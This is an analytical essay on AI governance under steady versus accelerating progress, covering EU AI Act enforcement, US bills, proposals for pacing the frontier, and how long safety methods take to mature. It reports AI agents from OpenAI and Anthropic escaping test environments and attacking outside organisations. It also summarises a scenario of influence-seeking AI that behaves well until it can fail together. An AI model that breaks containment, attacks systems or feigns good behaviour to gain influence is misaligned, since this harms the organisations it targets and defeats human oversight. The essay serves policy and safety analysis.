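The European Union already had the AI Act, and its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August. By then OpenAI had disclosed the attack, and Anthropic had said that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

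Even a December start would come five months after OpenAI's disclosure. At the recent doubling rate, the time horizon would grow about 2.6-fold in that time.

The Commission may also find that the law doesn't apply. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. If the exemption protects them, the Act has a gap at the research stage, where dangerous behaviour tends to appear first.

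American lawmakers are moving too, though most of the laws have yet to be passed. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state authority to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that the governor-elect promised to work with the legislature on this from January. They think Congress could also act quickly, but consider the states more promising. A law passed in mid-2027 would come about a year after the attack, which is fast for legislation.

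### Failure without an explosion

Christiano argued in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, that AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden leap. Machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure. A government can measure reported crime more easily than actual safety, and a company can measure profit more easily than whether it helps its customers. As AI takes over more decisions, society may keep improving these measures while the things people care about get worse. People have little reason to switch off any of the systems because each one seems to work.

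The essay also describes a more abrupt failure. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them influence. A war or a large cyberattack could then make many of them fail at once, after people had come to depend on them. The Hugging Face agents pursued a high score intensely, which fits Christiano's concern about measurable goals. But they were much easier to catch than the systems in the essay because they broke into another company.

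*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence through current trends and incentives, without any single transformative advance and even if AI never seeks power. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes. If AI does the work instead, governments and companies have less reason to serve them. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people in others, for example when companies that need few workers use their wealth to shape politics.

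*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of the process, in which widespread AI use pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Governments would have to manage how AI enters the economy and make sure people's needs are met, because making each AI model safer wouldn't solve the problem.

Narayanan argues that the human work left between AI's tasks is a reason for optimism because it helps people stay in control. People don't have to check every task if they have enough opportunities to oversee the whole process. In Korinek and colleagues' economic model, workers' total pay barely changes even in the extreme scenario, which suggests that people would keep much of their economic importance until at least 2030. Both arguments depend on some necessary work still needing people, and they offer little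 guidance on what happens if the share of such work keeps shrinking through the 2030s.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted. The criticism has some force, because people who lose jobs and influence may demand restrictions long before they become powerless. But a forecast of progress at the current rate already makes that assumption. The disempowerment argument is weaker on timing, because nobody can say how much influence people could lose before they could no longer win it back.

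### Misuse, and why very capable AI comes either way

People can misuse AI that is far from superintelligent. In a comment on the employees' statement, Dawn Song of Meta cites two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. In early December, the US government and eight companies, including Apple and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AI to gain other abilities that nobody planned for. He thinks the consequences could be terrifying if the American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead.

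Close competition therefore keeps any one company from dominating, but it also shortens the time before a dangerous ability reaches everyone. If freely downloadable models trail the best ones by nine months, defenders have nine months to repair the software that a new model can break into, and a constant rate of progress doesn't give them more time.

Smith suggests that the intelligence explosion may be the wrong frame for AI safety. Almost every discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent an explosion. Projections of steady progress support his doubts. On METR's recent trend, AI would reach year-long software tasks in July 2028 without further acceleration, and criminals and governments would have very capable AI by then. Williams similarly separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast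 it will get there.

Speed still affects how long people have to prepare. A society that could adapt to very capable AI over ten years might fail to do so in one. Smith's point is a good reason to prepare for very capable AI even if no explosion comes, but it doesn't make the two paths equally dangerous.

### How long a safety method has to mature

If a safety method takes *m* months to develop, test and adopt, and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>m/d</sup> over those *m* months. The table compares the long-run doubling time, the recent one, and the two months that METR's findings roughly imply for Anthropic.

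| Time to develop and adopt a method | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | 64 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times | 4,100 times |

A safety method that takes two years to test and adopt is practical at the long-run rate if it still works on AI with a time horizon 11 times as long. At the recent rate, it would have to work on AI with a horizon a hundred times as long, so researchers would do better to look for methods they can test and adopt within months.

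If progress is steady, developers at least have the same amount of time to find each new method. Suppose each method works for three doublings of the horizon. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, they have almost 11 months each time. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, they have about nine months to find the next method, four and a half for the one after and just over two for the third.

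AI could also speed up safety research. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano expects better scoring of AI's work to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will solve the problem during an intelligence explosion. If progress were steady, people would have more time to check AI's proposed solutions before depending on them.

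### Which rules fit which path?

A rule based on training compute gets weaker as software improves. Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If software efficiency triples every year, then three years later a company can match a model trained at that threshold with a twenty-seventh of the compute, and the law won't apply. With steady progress, regulators could lower the threshold by a predictable amount each year, though it would cover more and more companies. In a software intelligence explosion, efficiency could improve a thousandfold with no new chips, which would make the threshold nearly useless.

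The legal site Lawfare makes the related criticism that many American bills treat AI as a static technology and may define it in ways that don't fit later models.

Governments could also test models before companies release them. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the White House has a plan to vet frontier models and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-wide standards body to test them. Such tests cover most of the danger only if companies' internal models are about as capable as the models being tested. If the internal models were six months ahead, their horizon would be three times as long as that of the tested models at the recent rate, and eight times as long if horizons doubled every two months.

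Testing before release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test. Rules therefore need to cover internal use even if progress stays steady. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish test results, report regularly on their overall risks, and bring in independent evaluators.

Some proposals directly target the acceleration of AI research, as Anthropic's own threshold does. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Narayanan thinks regulating a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, is more important and practical than regulating training compute. Such a rule would have little effect if progress stays steady but could matter enormously if it accelerates. The rule would be difficult to enforce,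 because METR's estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that a company legally limited to twice the old pace could easily dispute a similar result.

### Staying on the current-rate path by choice

"Pacing the frontier" means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI improves. In their July statement, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that in September Amodei called for an actual slowdown and other major developers backed him.

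Amodei says progress would still seem fast and companies would keep training models. Halving Anthropic's present pace would return it to roughly its trend before October 2025. This kind of pacing would keep a company progressing at the current rate even after AI became able to accelerate its progress.

The pause Christiano wants is a stronger measure, because it would stop progress in algorithms. According to Patel, Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year without better algorithms, the time horizon would double about every 11 months, compared with every seven months on the long-run trend. The pause would therefore slow AI progress to below the current rate.

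*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four ways for the American government to pace frontier AI development. The simplest is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable. A more flexible rule would require companies to use perhaps 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. A company that had been using half its compute for everything else would have to cut that part to a tenth of its size. If the company's total compute kept growing fourfold a year, that part would take about 20 months to recover. Progress could then speed up again, so the government would have to measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

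Another option would let companies use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. At the recent rate, the newest models would have a horizon almost six times as long as the models allowed. The delay would slow the feedback loop, because each improvement would have to wait nine months before it could speed up research. Lifland and colleagues prefer a rule that sets a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month, and leaves companies to decide how to stay below it. They acknowledge that such a limit depends on subjective judgements, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it.

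Most of these rules need inspectors with extensive access to the companies. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies would also need a common measure of progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Models that predict text better are usually more capable, but later training, which perplexity captures poorly, can also make agents more dangerous.

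### Objections to slowing down

Agreements between competitors may break antitrust law. A lawsuit filed in September claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally coordinated to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination need government support for legal reasons. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A legal requirement would avoid much of this problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree on how fast to go.

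China is a harder problem. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Chinese critics call pacing a "Cold War tactic". Chinese companies could also catch up while American ones slowed down. Lifland and colleagues answer that Chinese companies would slow too, since they would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. American companies would then lose less of their lead, but China's own research would continue. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies isn't enough and proposes a United Nations process to work out how countries could verify limits on AI.

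Critics also ask what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei agrees that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He thinks today's models are informative enough that one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the risk. Another worry, raised in a November debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, is that if companies pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Waiting for a bigger warning might win more support, but only if the warning does limited damage.

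The companies' own actions also give little reason to expect a voluntary slowdown. According to a *New York Times* article that Hashim and colleagues quote, some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if its competitors carried on, and Amodei rejected the idea. In August, Siegler thought the frontier already seemed "sort of paused" without any formal agreement. But METR's estimate for October suggests that Anthropic was speeding up internally around that time, so fewer public releases are poor evidence that companies are slowing development.

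### What to do without knowing the path

Erdil gives a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent. Both agree that the world needs a workable plan either way. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a similar strategy from RAND, meant to keep America's options open. It includes investing in safety research, tools for verifying agreements and emergency plans.

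| Measure | If progress stays steady | If research accelerates sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside AI companies | Help catch failures during internal tests | Let outsiders see models the public can't use |
| Better protection against theft of models | Keeps dangerous abilities from criminals for longer | Makes it harder to steal a far more capable model |
| Repairing software and replacing weak encryption | Limits misuse as abilities spread | Limits some early damage |
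| Emergency plans and shutdown powers | Help after a major attack or accident | May be the only response fast enough |
| Compute limits that regulators update every year | Keep track of the most capable models | Fail if software improves much faster than expected |
| Long programmes of retraining | Help people change occupation | Finish too late for many workers |
| A nine-month delay on AI used in AI research | Slows research with little benefit | Weakens the feedback loop |

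The top four measures are worth taking whether or not progress stays steady. Compute limits and retraining need years to work, so they help mainly if it does.

The delay on AI used in research is useful mainly against an explosion, and imposing it as a precaution could sacrifice a lot of progress. The current rate may come to depend on growing help from AI, in which case the delay would push progress below that rate. A government could avoid most of this loss by preparing the rule and the inspections now and applying the delay only once research had clearly begun to accelerate. It would then need to detect the acceleration within weeks, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic took almost three months.
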